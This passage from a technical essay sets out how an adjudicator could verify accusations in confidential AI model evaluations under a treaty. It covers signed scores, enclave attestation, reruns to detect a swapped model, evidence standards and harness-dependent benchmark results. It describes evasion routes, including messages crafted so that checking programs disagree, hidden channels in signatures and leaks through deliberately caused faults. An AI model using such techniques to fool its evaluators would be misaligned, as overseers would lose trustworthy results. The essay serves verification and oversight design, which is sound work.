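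An entry in field 7 might read "only the developer could use key 12 on March 9". The accused can see from this entry what it can contest. If researchers break a signature scheme years later, the adjudicator can also use these entries to search its archive for every ruling that relied on that scheme.

### Which evidence fits which violation

The five violations need more than five rows, because the available evidence depends on how the parties ran the test.

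| Violation | Best evidence | What the adjudicator runs | What it learns | Who could forge the evidence | Practical now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model, enclave | Attestation report and the developer's signed upload | Signature checks and a comparison of commitments | The uploaded weights were not the committed ones | Anyone with a stolen hardware key and a signed upload | Yes, if the model fits in the enclave |
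| Swapped model, developer's own machines | **No certificate** | A rerun, if the agreement allows it | Whether sampled answers match | – | Only as a design |
| Changed test items, enclave | Attestation report and the evaluator's signed upload | The same checks | The uploaded items were not the committed ones | Anyone with a stolen hardware key and a signed upload | Yes |
| Changed test items, no enclave | **No certificate** | A check of items that the evaluator discloses afterwards | Whether those items match the root | – | Yes, for items the evaluator can give up |
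| Misreported score, accused signed both scores | The two signed scores | Signature checks and a comparison | Both scores | Anyone with the accused's signing key | Yes |
| Misreported score, accused signed only the false one | Attestation report with the score; without an enclave, **no certificate** | Checks of the report | The true score | Anyone with a stolen hardware key | Yes, in an enclave |
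| Conflicting signed statements | The two messages | Signature checks and a comparison | That the messages conflict | Anyone with the accused's signing key | Yes |
| Reading a secret by breaking the protocol | PVC certificate | A recomputation of the faulty step | Which message was wrong | Anyone with the accused's signing key | Only for small programs |
| Reading a secret by breaking into an enclave | **No certificate** | Nothing | Nothing | – | No |

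A developer's signature on its upload does not by itself protect an honest developer from a false accusation. An evaluator with a stolen hardware key could take the signed, encrypted weights and forge a report claiming that the wrong weights were inside. The developer should therefore keep the key it used to encrypt the upload, so that it can show inspectors in a sealed room what the file contained.

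An accuser without a certificate can still submit a file, but the agreement should treat it as a request for a rerun or an inspection. For such a file, the checking program should output "no certificate" rather than "invalid", which might suggest that the accuser faked something.

### A developer that signs two scores

Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model that scores above 600 out of 1,000 on a test of dangerous abilities. On March 3, a developer's model scores 620. The developer and the evaluator sign the final score, and the evaluator deposits a hash of the signed message with the adjudicator that evening. On March 9, the developer signs a report to the treaty body that gives the score as 540, and the treaty body approves the model. The evaluator sees the approval on March 20 and asks for a copy of the report.

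Its file contains the two signed messages, their salts, the registry entries and the record of the deposit. Field 6 is empty because two contradictory signatures are proof enough. The whole file takes up a few kilobytes.

The adjudicator's program works through the rule:

1. The hashes in the file match the agreement and test program on record.
2. The registry lists the developer's key as valid on March 3 and March 9.
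3. Both of the developer's signatures are valid.
4. Both messages name the same session and are of the kind "final score".
5. The contents and salts match the signed hashes, and the scores are 620 and 540.
6. The program outputs "valid: developer, rule 3".

This takes less than a second. The developer then has 48 hours to respond in private, if the agreement copies that period from the test-ban treaty.

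The developer might say that someone stole its signing key. The evaluator could not have produced the false report alone, because the report came from the treaty body's files. A thief would have had to sign the report and submit it to the treaty body without the developer noticing. The treaty body can make this difficult by sending the developer a confirmation of every report it receives.

The developer might instead say it left out 80 questions it considered unfair. Field 2 settles this, because the test program both sides signed counts all 1,000 questions. If the developer says an employee typed the wrong number, it has still broken rule 3, which does not mention intent, but the adjudicator can reduce the penalty.

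The ruling finds that the certificate is valid and that the proven act breaks rule 3. It does not establish that 620 is the correct score, because both sides could have signed a number from a faulty program. The agreement can provide that the score with both signatures counts until someone proves otherwise, and on that basis the treaty body withdraws its approval. The adjudicator has seen two scores but none of the weights or test items.

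### A suspected swap with only signed answers

In a harder case, the developer commits to the model it sells and answers the 1,000 test items through an online service, which it has promised not to log. It signs every answer. The answers are much worse than the product's answers to similar questions, and the evaluator suspects a weaker model produced them.

The program outputs "no certificate". All the signatures are valid, but the developer has signed only one commitment and one set of answers, and nothing in the file shows whether the committed weights produce those answers. The product's better results are suspicious, but the product may run with different instructions or tools.

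The agreement has to specify how to proceed from here. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a procedure for data centers. Devices on the network cables send hashes of all traffic to the other party, while the data center's owner keeps the data. The other party can later pick some of the hashes at random, and the owner must then load the matching data into an isolated group of computers, which repeat the computation and release only a minimal result. In a confidential evaluation, the developer's signed answers can replace the network hashes.

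1. The adjudicator draws 20 of the 1,000 answers at random. If the weaker model changed a fifth of all answers, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.
2. The developer loads its weights and the evaluator loads the 20 items. They use three sets of computers with different supply chains. The developer trusts one set, the evaluator another and a third party the last.
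3. Each set checks the weights and items against the commitments and repeats the 20 answers. In Cankaya's design, the fast processor that reruns the model never receives the answer it is supposed to reach, so a compromised processor cannot simply copy it.
4. The three sets compare their results before anything leaves the room, and release only the numbers of the answers that do not match.

Cankaya puts these computers inside the monitored data center, where only the owner's secrets need protection. A confidential evaluation must also protect the evaluator's test items, so a neutral site with guards from both sides would be better.

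An exact rerun also depends on what the developer recorded during the session. Cankaya lists five things: the type of chip, the exact weights in the number format used, how the chips divided the work, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together at each step). Only the batch size changes during a run. Cankaya argues that a different type of machine can use this information to reproduce the original rounding errors. A prototype has done so for a model with 4 billion parameters. If this also works for much larger models, the parties will not need to keep old chips for future disputes. The developer should sign the five entries together with its answers, before it knows which answers the adjudicator will draw.

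If the developer refuses to take part in the rerun or loads weights that do not match its commitment, Cankaya would treat this as an outright failure. The adjudicator can then rule that the developer broke its duty to open the commitment, if the agreement includes that duty, but it still does not know which model answered the questions.

If all 20 answers match, the developer probably ran the model it committed to. But it may have committed to the weaker model from the start, and only evidence about the product on sale could show this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest confirming that the evaluated code and weights match those deployed. Anthropic's planned prototype for tying outputs to specific weights, described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, could supply such evidence if it produces signatures that outsiders can check.

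Suppose instead that six of the 20 answers differ. If rounding has an independent 1 percent chance of changing each answer, the chance of six or more mismatches is about one in 29 million. But one wrong entry in the record, such as the batch size, could cause all six, so assuming independence would repeat the mistake from Sally Clark's trial.

The adjudicator should therefore let the developer correct the numerical settings once and repeat the rerun. It should not accept a change to the model's instructions, because the developer could search for ones that make the committed model give the weaker model's answers. If the mismatches remain, the parties look for the first step at which the runs differ. The adjudicator can then rule that the committed weights do not produce the answers the developer signed. The signed results of the rerun are now a certificate that the evaluator could not have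 made alone.

Reruns can leak information, because a party can deliberately cause faults and each fault can leak one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. The draft leaves open how to investigate a mismatch, partly because this is a political question. An evaluation agreement would have to specify this, as well as how long the developer must store the weights and the evaluator must store the test items, because nobody can repeat the test without both.

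People can sometimes provide information missing from the file. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. An employee who saw the swap might know that it affected only the afternoon's questions, and the adjudicator could then draw its sample from those. The rerun would also test whether the employee was telling the truth.

### Standards that could carry the file

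Several existing formats could carry parts of the file. The closest is an internet standard from June 2026, described in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). A company signs a statement about a product and registers it with a transparency service, which adds it to a permanent log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline. If the statement is confidential, the company can sign and register only a hash of it. As long as companies protect their keys, nobody can frame them for statements they did not sign.

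This would work well for dated commitments and signed messages, but some of its rules suit software companies better than rivals in a dispute. Birkholz and colleagues allow a company to replace a statement with a newer one about the same product. Under that rule, the developer in the first case could describe its report of 540 as an update to the earlier 620. The agreement must therefore bar either side from replacing a final score without the other's signature.

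A company can also choose which statements to register. An adjudicator should ignore any commitment without a receipt from before the session. Otherwise, a developer could prepare several commitments and present the most convenient one. If a thief copies the service's own signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft, which could remove a genuine entry. Registering each commitment with two independent services protects against this. The standard does not cover how to revoke stolen keys or who is liable for a false statement.

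*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a format for attestation reports. One report can contain another, which is useful when a machine combines processors from two manufacturers. Confidential details can also be kept outside the signed report, with only their hash included. But no entry is mandatory, and programs should normally ignore entries they do not recognize. An adjudicator's program that did not recognize the entry for debug mode would therefore accept a report it should reject. The parties can prevent this by using a profile, a stricter version of the format for one purpose, that makes certain entries compulsory.

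Lundblade and colleagues also let each verifier set its own rules for judging a report, so two adjudicators could reach different results from the same report. Because the reports describe only hardware and software, the evidence file needs a separate signed record of which person or organization was using the machine.

Software developers use the in-toto format to record how they built and tested a program. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement connects a claim to one or more files, which it identifies only by their hashes. *Attestation format*, documentation from the security company Xygeni, lists version 0.1 of an in-toto claim type for test results. This type could hold a score together with the hashes of the model and the test program, but the parties would have to add salts and the session, position and role fields.

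ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers how investigators identify, collect and preserve digital evidence, and how they document everyone who has handled it. These procedures are useful for a seized computer or a locked enclave. However, the guideline is written for investigators who can copy the data, which the adjudicator in a confidential evaluation is not allowed to do, and it does not cover how to analyze the evidence.

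None of these standards contains an accusation or a rule for deciding one. The first two support the same compact data format and signature format, so the parties could use them together and write the accusation, rule and assumptions themselves.

### Checking programs that agree

If each side writes its own checking program, the two programs may read the same file differently. For example, a message might contain the entry "score" twice, first as 620 and then as 540. Some programs use the first entry and others use the last, so one side's program could find a contradiction with the signed score when the other side's does not.

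A guilty developer could deliberately prepare a message on which the checking programs disagree, because an adjudicator should not convict when they do. The agreement should therefore allow only one way to write each message, and the session software should reject a message written any other way before the other side signs. The programs' test cases should include many files that ought to fail, such as one containing a genuine message from the wrong session or a signature with one altered bit.

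Some zero-knowledge proofs need a trusted setup, which should also take place before any dispute, because a party that expects an accusation could refuse to cooperate. The shortest proofs need a new setup whenever the rule changes. Several parties can run the setup jointly, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys its share of the secret values. The developer, the evaluator and the adjudicator should all take part, so that neither the developer nor the evaluator can forge proofs without the others' help. Cankaya cites a survey of 25 proof systems that identifies two families that need no trusted setup and should also resist quantum computers.

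### Files that must last for decades

Files kept for decades need signatures that resist quantum computers, such as those NIST specifies in FIPS 204. Each is 2,420 to 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Twenty of them add less than 100 kilobytes to a file.

However, a signer could hide a secret in the choices that FIPS 204 signatures leave open. RSA and BLS signatures can close this subliminal channel, but they do not resist quantum computers. To get both protections, a device that sees the other side's secret can sign with BLS, and a separate computer that never sees the secret can add a FIPS 204 signature the same day.

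Commitments stay secure for longer than signatures. A developer could claim in 2046 that a commitment from 2026 belongs to different weights only by finding other data with the same SHA-256 hash, which would take about 2¹²⁸ steps even with known quantum methods. The adjudicator can protect the rest of the archive by signing it again with a newer scheme, but must do so before the old one becomes unsafe, because a new signature on an old file cannot show that the file was genuine before.

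### One model with two valid scores

All these precautions fail if the parties have not agreed on how to run the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting.

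| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and the other because it shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI had argued for its own setup in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's harness to solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level on the official leaderboard.

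Many press reports then mixed the two kinds of score, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. They compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison itself.

Suppose a treaty restricted models that score above 80 percent on such a test. The developer could report 62.7 percent with a perfect proof of the computation, and the evaluator could accuse it of hiding a score of 99.9 percent with an equally good proof. Because both would be telling the truth, proofs of correct computation could not settle which score counts, and the treaty would have to specify it.

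The agreement should therefore fix the harness by its hash and specify the reasoning setting, the tools, the number of attempts and the spending limit. If the harness stores hidden reasoning, the developer should commit to that reasoning too, since a rerun may not reproduce the answers without it. A fixed harness can become outdated and make a new model look less capable than it is, so for a limit on dangerous abilities, the parties could require one run with a common harness and one with the developer's best harness, and count the higher score.
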